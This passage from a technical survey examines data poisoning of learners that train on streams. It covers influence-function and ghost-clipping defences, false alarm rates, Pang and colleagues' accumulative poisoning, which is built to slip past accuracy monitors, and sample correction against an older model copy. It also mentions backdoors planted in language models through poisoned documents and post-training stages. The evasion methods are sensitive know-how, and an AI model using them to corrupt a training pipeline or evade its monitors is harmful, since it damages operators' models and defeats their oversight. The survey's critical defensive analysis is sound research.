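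This test suits neural networks much less well. Fully retraining the network for every sample would take far too much compute, so the defender would have to take one trial step on the sample and test the result. With 50 test images, this takes about as much compute as 53 forward passes per sample, compared with three for training. Each trial step also produces a different network, so the machine can't batch the tests for different samples in the usual way. One step on one image changes a trained network so little that accuracy on 50 test images will nearly always stay the same. The defender would have to compare losses, which respond to smaller changes.

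RONI can only measure harm that appears in its test data. Nelson and colleagues also describe a focused attack, in which the attacker fills spam with words from one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter blocks that message. Fifty test emails are unlikely to include anything like that bid. Clean test images won't contain a backdoor pattern either, so RONI would probably miss most of the attacks that need the least poison.

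### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the learner retrained with one more sample. For a model that has settled at the lowest loss on n samples, adding a sample z changes the loss on trusted data by approximately

−(1/n) · (gradient of the trusted loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

All gradients are with respect to the parameters. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope for each parameter changes as any parameter changes. The product of the two gradients shows whether training on z pushes the model towards a higher trusted loss, and H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the existing data limit that push.

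In the one-number model, H is 1. Suppose the learner has a fixed set of 100 readings with a mean of 1, so θ = 1, and the trusted reading is 0. The trusted gradient is 1, and a new reading of 10 has a gradient of −9, so the formula predicts, without retraining, that the trusted loss will rise by 0.09. When the reading is included, the mean becomes 1.089 and the loss rises by 0.093.

The difficulty is the size of the Hessian H, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a linear classifier with 784 weights, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, H has about 615,000 entries, and inverting it takes less computation than one forward pass through ResNet-18. For ResNet-18 itself, which has 11 million parameters, H would fill about 480 terabytes.

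*Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence that needs relatively little computation. The defence applies influence functions to binary linear classifiers. A slab filter first removes obvious outliers. The learner then computes the Hessian, the gradient and the influence for each remaining point, and corrects high-influence points instead of discarding them. The defence by Collinge and colleagues that measures each point's impact on an online classifier has a similar aim.

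For large networks, software can multiply H by a vector without storing H itself. The defender can use this to approximate H⁻¹ times the trusted gradient iteratively, and then needs only one dot product with each new sample's gradient. But the next model update makes that result out of date, as it does with stored features. The formula also assumes that the model is at the minimum of a convex loss, and a network still training on a stream has not reached a minimum.

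An estimate without H takes less computation. One update on z with learning rate η changes the trusted loss by about −η times the product of the two gradients. With 100 trusted images and a batch of 100 new ones, computing the trusted gradient takes as much work as ordinary training, so the total roughly doubles even before the defender compares any samples. Pang and colleagues' attacker uses the same product to choose poison whose gradient opposes the gradient on validation data.

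### A separate gradient for every sample

Influence estimates and per-sample clipping both need information about each sample's gradient. Ordinary training never keeps these gradients, because the software adds them up as it goes. Keeping them requires memory proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters, as *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) notes. At four bytes per number, one gradient for an 11-million-parameter network takes about 45 megabytes, and a batch of 100 takes about 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on many graphics cards. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the same batch would need 3.2 terabytes.

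Per-sample clipping needs only the length of each gradient, and a method called ghost clipping finds the lengths without storing the gradients. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, let a be the input for one sample and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights consists of every number in a multiplied by every number in b, so its length is ‖a‖ · ‖b‖.

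If a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 2, 2), the gradient for the six weights is 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8. The squares of these add up to 225, so the gradient's length is 15, which is the length of a (5) times the length of b (3). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the learner can compute the length from 2,000 numbers it already has instead of a million products.

*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) and *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) both describe the full procedure:

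1. Run a forward and a backward pass, and compute each sample's gradient length in each layer.
2. Add up the squared lengths over all layers and take the square root, which gives the sample's total length n.
3. Multiply the sample's loss by min(1, C/n), treating this factor as a constant.
4. Run a second backward pass on the reweighted losses.

Multiplying each sample's loss by its clipping factor scales its gradient by the same factor, so the second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. The computation per sample rises from the equivalent of three forward passes to about five. Software can bring this closer to four by skipping the parameter gradients in the first backward pass.

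Text and images complicate step 1, because a layer applies the same weights at many positions. The gradient is a sum over positions, and its squared length is the sum of (aₛ·aₜ)(bₛ·bₜ) over every pair of positions s and t. These pairs can outnumber the weights. An early layer of ResNet-18 has about 37,000 weights but works at 1,024 positions, which makes more than a million pairs, so it is better to compute that layer's gradients directly, measure them and discard them. A late layer has 2.4 million weights but only 16 positions, or 256 pairs. If the learner uses whichever method needs less memory in each layer and handles one layer at a time, a batch of 100 needs tens of megabytes instead of 4.5 gigabytes.

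*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* gives general memory estimates for language models. Ignoring constant factors, storing every text's gradient takes B·L·d² numbers, where B is the batch size, L the number of layers and d their width. Ghost clipping and its close relatives take B times the smaller of d² and T², where T is the length of the text. For 100 texts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 32 layers of width 4,096, these methods reduce the total from 54 billion numbers to about 105 million. The saving shrinks as texts get longer, and the paper describes the remaining memory use as prohibitive for very large models.

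The method also requires each layer to have its own parameters, because otherwise adding up squared lengths in step 2 gives the wrong result. Many language models use one matrix both to read words in and to choose the next word, and that matrix gets a gradient from each use. If the two gradients are (3, 0) and (1, 0), their sum has a length of 4, but adding their squared lengths and taking the square root gives only about 3.2, so the learner would clip too little. Batch normalisation causes a different problem. It makes each sample's loss depend on the rest of the batch, so no sample has a gradient entirely its own.

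Some designs take longer in order to save memory. *FlashDP* (2025) describes a version of ghost clipping that sets a separate limit for each layer and computes every per-sample gradient twice, once to measure it and once to clip it. Per-sample clipping is slower than ordinary training, but for a network the size of ResNet-18, neither the memory use nor the extra backward pass is nearly as demanding as a seven-step adversarial search.

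### What to do with the flagged samples

A detector that runs fast enough can still produce more alarms than anyone can handle. Suppose a service receives a million samples a day and 0.1% of them are poisoned. Its detector catches 93.1% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5.6% of the clean ones. Lin and colleagues found these rates for spectral signatures against an attack that uses a fixed pattern and wrong labels. The detector would flag 931 of the 1,000 poisoned samples and 55,944 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about 1.6% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

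The share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on how rare poison is. If 10% of the samples were poisoned, about 65% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 0.09% before even half of them were. Catching more of the poison hardly helps, since even if the detector caught all of it, only 1.8% of its alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 5.6%.

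If the service discarded everything the detector flags, it would lose about one honest sample in eighteen. These losses would probably be harder to accept than random ones, because detectors tend to flag new groups of customers and other honest changes. The detector would also let through 69 poisoned samples a day, or 276 in four days, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the language models Souly and colleagues tested.

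Human review of the flagged samples would recover most of the legitimate ones. At ten seconds each, reviewing 56,875 samples would take 158 hours, or a full working day for about twenty people. Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, only six were ready to assign any staff to deal with attacks on machine learning.

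## Poisoning spread over many batches

An operator who can't review thousands of flagged samples can monitor the model's accuracy instead. A background process regularly tests the model on held-out data with known labels and halts training if accuracy falls too far. Pang and colleagues designed accumulative poisoning to defeat this kind of monitor. Their attack keeps accuracy nearly level for up to a thousand updates, then makes it collapse in a single update.

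### What an accuracy monitor catches

The amount of computation needed for monitoring depends on how often the test runs. Testing on 1,000 held-out images after every batch of 100 takes 1,000 forward passes, while training on the batch takes the equivalent of about 300. Testing after every tenth batch adds only about a third to the training computation. The operator also has to allow for chance. If the true accuracy is 82%, a test on 1,000 images will typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points, so an alarm triggered by a one-point fall would often go off when the true accuracy hadn't changed.

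Monitoring accuracy is good enough against an attacker who tries to do as much harm as possible with every batch. Accuracy falls over several updates, the monitor halts training, and the operator restores a saved copy of the model. Even a strong poisoned update may leave a model that mostly works. In one of Pang and colleagues' tests, with gradients clipped at 10, a single poisoned update lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

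### Making the model fragile

Accumulative poisoning begins with a long accumulative phase, in which slightly poisoned batches change the model without much affecting its accuracy. The trigger batch follows. As the previous section explained, one update changes the loss on held-out data by about −η times the product of two gradients, one computed on the held-out data and one on the batch. Normally they point in similar directions, so training on an honest batch also lowers the loss on other honest data. The attacker wants them to point in opposite directions:

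minimise g_val · g_trigger, while keeping validation loss ≤ its value before the attack + γ

Here g_val is the gradient on held-out validation data, g_trigger is the gradient on the trigger batch, and γ is the small rise in loss that the attacker thinks will go unnoticed. Both gradients depend on the model's parameters, which the accumulative phase gradually shifts. This attacker therefore chooses the state of the model that receives the last batch as well as the batch's contents, while an ordinary poisoner can choose only the contents.

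Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and predicts u × v. We need the second parameter to show how this works, because the one-number model's loss determines how steep its slope is. Suppose also that the validation readings average 0.9 and the next honest batch happens to average 1.1. The model predicts 1 if u and v are both 1, and also if u = 10 and v = 0.1, so no test of its predictions can tell these two versions apart.

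A model that predicts u × v gives the same prediction, 1, when u and v are both 1 as when u is 10 and v is 0.1, but the two versions react very differently to the next batch. The gradient for v is the error times u, so an error of −0.1 gives a gradient of −0.1 in the first version and −1 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves both parameters in the first version to 1.01 and the prediction to 1.02. In the second version, v doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the prediction jumps from 1 to about 2. An attacker who slowly raises u while lowering v to match therefore makes the model fragile without changing its predictions.

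A deep network has millions of parameters and presumably many such trade-offs between them. The trigger batch can then be completely clean, so even a perfect filter for poisoned samples would let it through. Pang and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, which an attacker sets off by altering an input to the finished model. In accumulative poisoning, training on the trigger batch sets off the damage, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the inputs the model later classifies.

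Restoring a saved copy of the model may not help much either. A copy saved just before the collapse has normal accuracy but is equally fragile. The operator has to restore one from before the accumulative phase, and it is hard to tell from the accuracy record when that phase began.

### Altered gradients and altered images

Pang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes, or 20,000 updates with batches of 100. They then attacked it for 1,000 updates, so about 4.8% of all its training samples were poisoned. In their best-known result, accuracy fell 1.3 points to 82.09% over the accumulative phase, then dropped to 27.66% after one update on a clean trigger batch.

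The paper's introduction describes this as a danger of real-time data in general, but the figures match its simulation of federated learning, where the attacker alters gradients directly. A longer accumulative phase did more damage. In one set of runs, accuracy after a clean trigger batch was 84% following 50 poisoned updates, 63% following 200 and 42% following 500. When the attacker also poisoned the trigger batch, accuracy fell to 16% after 500 updates.

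An attacker who could change only the images did much less harm. These changes are small enough that people would hardly notice them. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the trigger batch alone. In the poisoned rows, the attacker kept improving the trigger batch throughout the accumulative phase.

| Trigger batch | Fall without accumulative phase | Fall with accumulative phase |
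|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 4.0 |
| Pixels changed by up to 8 levels | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Up to 16 levels | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Up to 25 levels | 2.9 | 11.0 |

The accumulative phase roughly quadruples the damage from a poisoned trigger batch, but the model still ends up about 70% accurate. Pang and colleagues got a slightly larger fall in accuracy, 12.0 points, by also raising the optimiser's momentum, the share of the previous update that it repeats in the next one, from 0.9 to 1.1. The learner controls that setting, so an attacker who can only send data couldn't change it.

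The gap between the two simulations makes sense because small changes to an image can produce only some gradients, whereas a malicious device in federated learning can send any gradient within the server's limit. For an ordinary service that learns from users' data, a fall of 10 or 12 points is therefore a better guide to the threat than a fall of 54.

### Four detectors and a clipping limit

Pang and colleagues tried four anomaly scores on the altered images: kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and both versions of the Gaussian score. Samples from the accumulative phase looked more normal on all four scores than samples from an ordinary poisoning attack.

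However, they plot average scores and don't set a threshold for rejecting samples, so the results include neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. A detector might still catch a useful share of the poison. They also tested the detectors only against the weaker version of the attack. In the federated simulation, the server receives gradients and has no images to score.

The team tested clipping in the federated simulation by limiting the length of the gradient. The figures below are accuracy after the trigger batch. The main result uses a strength of 0.02, which they found balanced secrecy and damage well.

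| Attack | No clipping | Limit 10 | Limit 1 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned update, strongest setting | 10.2% | 72.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| Accumulative, strength 0.02 | 21.7% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |
| Accumulative, strength 0.08 | 11.2% | 21.2% | 61.9% | 76.6% |

Clipping gradients at 1 stops the single poisoned update, which needs a very long gradient to work, but only weakens accumulative poisoning. Clipping at 0.1 nearly stops accumulative poisoning at the lower strength. Some of the accuracy loss in the lower two rows may have occurred before the trigger batch arrived, especially at a strength of 0.08, where the attacker puts less weight on staying hidden.

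A tight clipping limit helps in the two-parameter model. When u = 10 and v = 0.1, clipping the gradient at 0.1 means the trigger batch moves the prediction only to 1.1 instead of 2. Clipping also slows the accumulative phase, because moving u from 1 to 10 now takes at least 900 updates. But an attacker could continue until u = 100 and v = 0.01, when a single clipped update would double the prediction.

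A limit that works on one dataset may also fail on another. Pang and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST's handwritten digits, limiting each parameter's gradient instead of the gradient's total length. With the tightest limit, 0.1, an ordinary poisoned update left accuracy at 98%, but accumulative poisoning reduced it to 51% after 200 updates. On CIFAR-10, the same limit left accuracy at 64% after 1,000 updates. More clean training beforehand didn't help much. Without clipping, a network trained for 100 clean passes over CIFAR-10 still fell to about 25% accuracy, compared with 22% for one trained for 40 passes.

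Tight clipping also slowed the model's learning on clean data, so a service would pay for this protection every day.

In these tests, the server clipped only the combined gradient, so an attacker who controls one device in a hundred can still cancel the other 99 updates and substitute any gradient within the clipping limit. If the server clipped each device's update before combining them, the attacker would need many more devices, or a much longer accumulative phase, to do the same damage.

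### What the attacker needs

In all these experiments, the attacker knows the model's parameters at every update. This is realistic in federated learning, where the server sends the current model to the devices, but a company that trains on its own servers has no reason to publish its parameters. The attacker also needs to know what the trigger batch will contain. If that batch is clean, the attacker must either predict an honest batch exactly or supply the whole batch.

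In the main tests with altered images, the attacker controlled every image in every batch, but Pang and colleagues also tried smaller shares. When the attacker kept improving the trigger batch, it caused a loss of 12.0 points at full control, 8.3 points with half of each batch poisoned and 6.2 points with a tenth. With a fixed trigger batch, the losses were 6.7, 3.1 and 2.2 points. A stranger who supplies a tenth of a stream could therefore still cause a sudden loss, but probably one that a company could survive and would notice at once.

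Preparing the poison also takes longer than the paper's timing suggests. The paper reports 2.47 seconds per batch, barely more than the 2.33 seconds for ordinary poisoning, but that is for a ten-step search, and the accuracy tests on altered images used 100 steps. If the time grows in proportion, each batch takes about 25 seconds and the full accumulative phase takes almost seven hours. An attacker who sends gradients doesn't need this search.

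The simulated learner was also unusually vulnerable to poisoning. It kept its initial learning rate of 0.1 throughout, and its accuracy of 83% is low for this network, which reached 94.6% in the tests by Tao and colleagues. Developers normally lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which should weaken both the accumulative phase and the trigger batch. The stream repeated the same small photographs, with no drift. The attack could still work on a real system, but the 54-point fall in accuracy in this simulation is not a reliable estimate of the damage there.

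Some tests on more realistic streams use much simpler poison. *Online AutoML* (2026) added wrong labels and random noise to a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices. At the highest poisoning rate, the best models with adversarial training had F1-scores of 0.904 with wrong labels and 0.933 with noise. The F1-score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is a perfect score. Neither kind of poison builds towards a later batch, so these results are weak evidence about protection against accumulative poisoning.

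### Earlier and later attacks on streams

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) exploited the order of a stream before Pang and colleagues did. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, they attacked linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 samples. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, may alter a limited number of samples, and calculates how each change will affect every later version of the model. Pang and colleagues describe this attack as greedily lowering accuracy at each update, but that description is unfair because the attack can target the final model.

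Wang and Chaudhuri found that the best position for poisoned samples depended on the learning rate. If only the final model mattered and the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, their attacks mostly altered samples near the end. In the one-number model, each new reading reduces the influence of earlier readings by a tenth, so a poisoned reading keeps only about a tenth of its effect after 22 more. If the learning rate fell quickly, the attacks altered samples near the beginning, before the updates became too small to matter. Learners with a quickly falling rate were also the easiest to poison.

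They suggested, but did not test, a defence that makes predictions with the average of the parameters over the latter half of the stream so far. This would dilute one destructive update among hundreds of others and give a monitor time to react. But it suits their linear classifiers better than neural networks. In the model with two parameters, averaging (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) gives (5.5, 0.55), which predicts about 3 even though both original pairs predict 1.

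An attacker can plan ahead without knowing what data will arrive. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) describes an attacker who sees only the current model and the samples that have already arrived. At every step, the attacker simulates a possible future from past data, plans a series of changes, makes the first one and then plans again. In one test, the attacker tried to push two cluster centres away from the data. The attacker's total score combined distance from the goal with the size of the changes, so lower is better for the attacker. It was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for an attacker who considered only the current step, 1,265 for the planner and 1,256 for an attacker who knew the entire stream.

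The planner made large changes at first and then needed only small ones to keep the model where it was. This is almost the reverse of accumulative poisoning, which has little visible effect until it does its damage at the end, so a monitor would have a better chance of catching the planner's attack early. Planning was also slow, with 300 attack steps on real data taking up to 24 hours on a 12-core processor for simple models with at most 30 features.

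Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found a different way for accuracy to give no warning. Their attacker changes only the labels, by mixing each true label with the label the attacker wants:

altered label = (1 − a) × true label + a × attacker's label

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the attacker wants the opposite of the truth. At a = 0.4, a true label of +1 becomes +0.2. A linear learner that trains on large batches then produces outputs that are much too small but have the correct sign, so its accuracy stays at 100%. At a = 0.6, the label becomes −0.2 and accuracy falls to zero. Tests with several image classifiers also showed a sharp collapse beyond a critical strength. An operator who monitored the loss instead of accuracy could detect this attack before accuracy fell, because the outputs shrink long before their signs change. Monitoring the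 loss wouldn't work against accumulative poisoning, which also keeps the loss nearly level.

Small batches make this attack more effective. The attacker weighs the benefit of moving the model against a cost C for altering labels. With batches of P samples, the model ends up, on average, this fraction of the way to the attacker's target:

1 / (C · P/(P + 2) + 1)

With C = 2, that is 0.60 for a learner that updates on single samples and 0.38 for one that uses batches of ten, so on average only the single-sample learner passes the halfway point where accuracy collapses. Larger batches no longer protect the learner if the attacker can change each sample differently. The attack is considerably weaker if the attacker controls only part of each batch. In large batches, an attacker who controls a tenth of the samples faces ten times the effective cost.

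Margiotta and colleagues also report that looking one step ahead works nearly as well as knowing the whole future, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The difference is that Margiotta and colleagues tune the weight of that next step on past data so that it stands in for all later effects, while Zhang and colleagues' short-sighted attacker gives the future no extra weight. They did not test any defences.

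An attacker can also spread poison over the several stages of a language model's training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who plants the same backdoor pattern in up to three successive stages after the initial training. The attacker aims to keep the quality scores for the model's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, so monitoring those scores would be no more useful than monitoring accuracy.

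Looking at more than one update at a time could help. Hu and Duan point out that a single large update may come from a poisoned task or from a clean one correcting earlier damage, so they compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. They prove that this protects the learner if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed as the sequence grows. But accumulative poisoning slightly alters every batch in a long phase, so two neighbouring updates would probably look normal until the trigger batch. Zhu and colleagues built a defence specifically for this attack that compares the model with a much older copy of itself.

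## Clipping, adversarial training and sample correction on one simulated stream

An attacker who tailors each sample to the current model has no reason to consider what an older copy of that model would output. The two copies' outputs may therefore differ considerably on a poisoned sample, even if it looks normal to a person. Zhu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, compared it with gradient clipping and adversarial training on the same simulated stream, and timed all three.

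### Comparing the model with an older copy

The learner saves a copy of itself partway through its clean training, before the stream begins. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, clean training lasted 40 passes over the data and the saved copy came from pass 20. The learner then handles each arriving batch as follows:

1. Run every sample through the current model and the old copy.
2. Measure how much the two sets of class probabilities differ. Zhu and colleagues call this difference Memorization Discrepancy.
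3. Leave a sample alone if its discrepancy is no higher than a threshold.
4. Otherwise, alter the sample slightly to lower the current model's loss on it, and measure again. Stop when the discrepancy falls to the threshold or the steps run out.
5. Train on the batch, using the corrected samples in place of the originals.

The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(x) = Σ pₖ(old) · log( pₖ(old) / pₖ(current) )

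where pₖ is the probability that a model gives to class k. Suppose the threshold is 0.52. The old copy gives one image a 60% chance of being a bird and 40% of being a plane, and the current model gives it 90% and 10%. The discrepancy is 0.31, so the learner leaves the image alone. For a second image, the old copy's probability for "bird" is 90% and the current model's is 30%. That gives 0.79, and the learner corrects the image. (The paper's definition and its algorithm put the two models in opposite orders. The numbers then differ, but either order flags only the second image.)

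The correction in step 4 is the search step from adversarial training with its sign reversed:

x ← x − δ · sign(gradient with respect to x)

where δ is the step size, and the total change to each pixel stays within a fixed budget. Adversarial training makes every input harder, while this makes suspicious inputs easier. The aim is to undo what the attacker did. A lower loss usually also means a shorter gradient, so the correction probably works partly as a mild form of clipping. It resembles the recipe for unlearnable examples, too, except that here the learner applies it to samples it would rather not learn from.

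The threshold has to rise because the current model keeps moving away from the fixed old copy, which raises the scores of honest samples too. The threshold for batch m is μ + τm. On CIFAR-10, μ was 0.5 and τ was 0.02, so the threshold rose from 0.52 for the first batch to 0.70 for the tenth.

With ResNet-18 and a copy 20 passes old, the average discrepancy was 0.47 for clean samples and 1.58 for poisoned ones. With a copy four passes old, the averages were closer, at 0.43 and 0.73. Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the gap, but its proof assumes that differences in output are proportional to differences in loss, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

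### Accuracy with and without an attack

The simulation follows Pang and colleagues' set-up, with the same network, batches of 100 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. After clean training, the attacker sends slightly altered images and releases the trigger batch once the training loss has risen by a set amount. The table gives accuracy after the trigger batch, and accuracy after 100 clean batches with no attacker. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

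| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 50.4% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 32.6% |
| Clipping | 86.2% | 75.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 49.5% | 44.4% |
| Sample correction | 84.7% | 77.3% | 94.7% | 88.8% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

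All three defences prevent most of the collapse. On CIFAR-10, clipping and adversarial training perform almost equally well under attack but differ greatly on clean data. The model began the stream at 86.3% accuracy. A hundred clean batches of adversarial training, a fifth of one pass over the data, lowered its accuracy to 77.2%, a loss of nine points, compared with eleven under attack. Clipping lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point on the clean stream.

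Sample correction did slightly better under attack than the other defences on all three datasets. It beat the next best defence by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on SVHN and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, where its result varied by about 1.4 points between runs. Four later variants of adversarial training left CIFAR-10 accuracy between 68.4% and 76.2%, and the best of them came within about a point of sample correction.

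Whether sample correction or clipping is better depends on how often attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10, sample correction is 2.2 points better than clipping under attack and 1.5 points worse on clean data. If every point of accuracy is equally valuable, sample correction is better overall only when the model is in the damaged state more than about 40% of the time. On CIFAR-100, where clipping is 5.2 points better on clean data, the threshold is 76%. On SVHN, sample correction is slightly better both under attack and on clean data.

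Clipping beat ordinary training even on clean data, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to clipping slowing the training down. An operator would probably get some of the same gain by lowering the constant learning rate, so the row with no defence is a weak baseline.

The attack was also much less stealthy than accumulative poisoning is supposed to be. Without a defence, a single poisoned batch lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.3% to 75.7% before the trigger batch arrived. With any of the defences, three poisoned batches lowered it to about 80%. Testing accuracy after every batch would have revealed this attack. Pang and colleagues' attack ran for as many as 1,000 updates with hardly any visible effect. The comparison is therefore more informative about short, strong attacks than about slow, gradual ones.

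No defence worked for long. In a separate run with sample correction, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 77.1% by the fifth poisoned batch. Keeping the model's current parameters secret helped only a little. Accuracy after the trigger batch was between 78.2% and 79.7% when the attacker prepared the poison on older copies of the network, and 77.3% when the attacker had the current model.

### A stream of a thousand samples a second

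Zhu and colleagues measured the training time per batch on Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. Each batch holds 100 samples, so dividing 100 by that time gives the number of samples a learner can handle each second. The last column applies this rate to a stream that delivers 1,000 samples a second, or one batch every tenth of a second.

| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Seconds per batch of 100 | Samples per second | Growth of backlog |
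|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0206 | 4,854 | none |
| Clipping | 0.0253 | 3,953 | none |
| Adversarial training | 0.3735 | 268 | 732 per second |
| Sample correction | 0.3241 | 309 | 691 per second |

Clipping easily keeps up with the stream, adding less than 5 milliseconds per batch. This small delay suggests that the learner clipped the batch's averaged gradient rather than each sample's gradient. Adversarial training falls behind by about 730 samples per second. After an hour, 2.6 million samples are waiting, and a new sample will wait 2.7 hours before the model learns from it.

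Four cards splitting each batch would keep up, finishing in about 0.093 seconds if coordination took no time. A single card nearly four times as fast would also keep up. An operator who could afford neither could run adversarial training on 268 of every 1,000 samples and discard the rest at random. This would leave the poisoned share unchanged, but the model would follow genuine drift at about a quarter of the speed.

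Sample correction was hardly faster than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where it added 86% as much time per batch. On SVHN it added only 14% as much and took 0.0689 seconds per batch, or 1,451 samples a second, so it would keep up with the stream. The threshold seems to explain the difference. Over the first eleven clean batches, the average discrepancy of SVHN images stayed between 0.08 and 0.22, far below the threshold, so few of them would have needed correction. On CIFAR-10, the clean average rose from 0.29 to 0.78 and passed the threshold at the tenth batch.

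Zhu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could deliberately slow the learner down. The running time depends on how many samples exceed the threshold, and an attacker can choose samples that do. Enough of them might slow the SVHN learner to roughly the speed of adversarial training, about 275 samples a second, even if the correction made every one harmless.

### Setting the threshold

The operator needs clean data to choose μ and τ, and has to choose them again for each old copy. With a copy from pass 30 and the threshold tuned for pass 20, accuracy after the trigger batch was 63.6%. Retuning brought it back to 76.8%. A copy from pass 10 worked about equally well with either threshold.

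Even a well-tuned threshold flags a lot of clean data. On clean streams, 28% of CIFAR-10 checks and 24% of CIFAR-100 checks triggered a correction. A filter that discarded that much data would be hard to accept, but small corrections do much less harm, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed level with ordinary training.

In another test on CIFAR-10, a high threshold let 87.5% of the poison through, a medium one 37.5% and a low one 12.5%. Accuracy was 87.1%, 83.7% and 80.8% respectively. Those detection figures deserve little weight because all three are exact eighths, so the test may have involved as few as eight items.

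The rising threshold creates a bigger problem on a long stream. After 180 batches, or 18 seconds at ten batches a second, it reaches 4.1, the highest average discrepancy that poisoned samples had in any of the ResNet tests, even with a copy 36 passes old. The experiments on clean data lasted 100 batches, so they ended before this could matter. A real service would have to keep replacing the old copy and estimating a new threshold from fresh clean data, and a more recent copy might already be partly poisoned.

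Concept drift could cause trouble well before then. Once the current model has learned a new kind of honest sample, its predictions for those samples will differ from the old copy's, and the learner will start correcting the samples. Zhu and colleagues compared poison with unfamiliar images by showing house numbers to a CIFAR-10 network, and the discrepancy of the poisoned images changed more with the age of the copy. That is mildly reassuring, but they did not test a model that had gradually learned the unfamiliar data.

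### Where the signal reverses, and an attacker who knows about it

The method assumes that poisoned samples have the higher discrepancy, but whether they do depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with VGG-11, an older image network, using copies between 4 and 36 passes old.

| Age of the copy, in passes | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
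|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

On VGG-11, clean samples had the higher average at five of these ages, including 20 passes, the age used for the main CIFAR-10 results. A learner that used VGG-11 with those settings would probably correct clean samples about as often as poisoned ones. The signal became strong only with copies at least 28 passes old. The paper overstates the pattern by presenting it as general across networks. An operator would have to check it on the network in use, which requires making some poisoned samples.

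Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and has the old copy. This attacker adds a penalty for high discrepancy to the attack's objective. Accuracy after the trigger batch was 51.3% with no penalty, and 59.9%, 69.8% and 74.9% with increasingly heavy penalties, so the attacker had to give up most of the damage to stay hidden.

That result is encouraging, but the learner in this test had no defence. The test therefore measured how much harm a stealthier attack can do, but not whether the attack would have stayed below the threshold. If the lightest penalty were enough to escape correction, accuracy would drop to about 60%, compared with 77.3% after the ordinary attack on a defended model. The test also covers only one way of hiding an attack. An attacker could instead wait for the threshold to rise, or make smaller changes over many more batches.

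In federated learning there are no images to correct, so the team used the discrepancy to decide when to clip. After 500 poisoned updates, accuracy was 79.8% with this method, 79.0% with ordinary clipping and 69.2% without a defence.

### Adversarial training on network traffic

Adversarial training did even worse on another kind of stream. *Online AutoML* (October 2026) tested it on IoTID20, a set of traffic records from internet-connected devices. The paper used five learners that grow decision trees as samples arrive. Two of them, the Hoeffding tree and its adaptive version, use a single tree, and the other three combine many.

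Such trees don't provide a gradient for finding the worst nearby input, and the "adversarial training" in this study is a simpler procedure. The learner copies each arriving batch, applies the attacker's method to the copy, and trains on both versions, so the defender has to know the type of attack in advance. To defend against label flipping, the learner adds mislabelled samples to its own data even when no one is attacking.

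The table shows accuracy when the attacker flips none, 40% or all of the labels.

| Learner | No defence: 0 / 40% / 100% | With defence: 0 / 40% / 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2 / 94.2 / 5.8 | 5.8 / 5.8 / 5.8 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2 / 94.2 / 5.8 | 94.2 / 5.8 / 70.3 |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8 / 19.1 / 5.8 | 42.9 / 29.6 / 54.3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2 / 83.9 / 5.8 | 12.3 / 7.6 / 5.8 |
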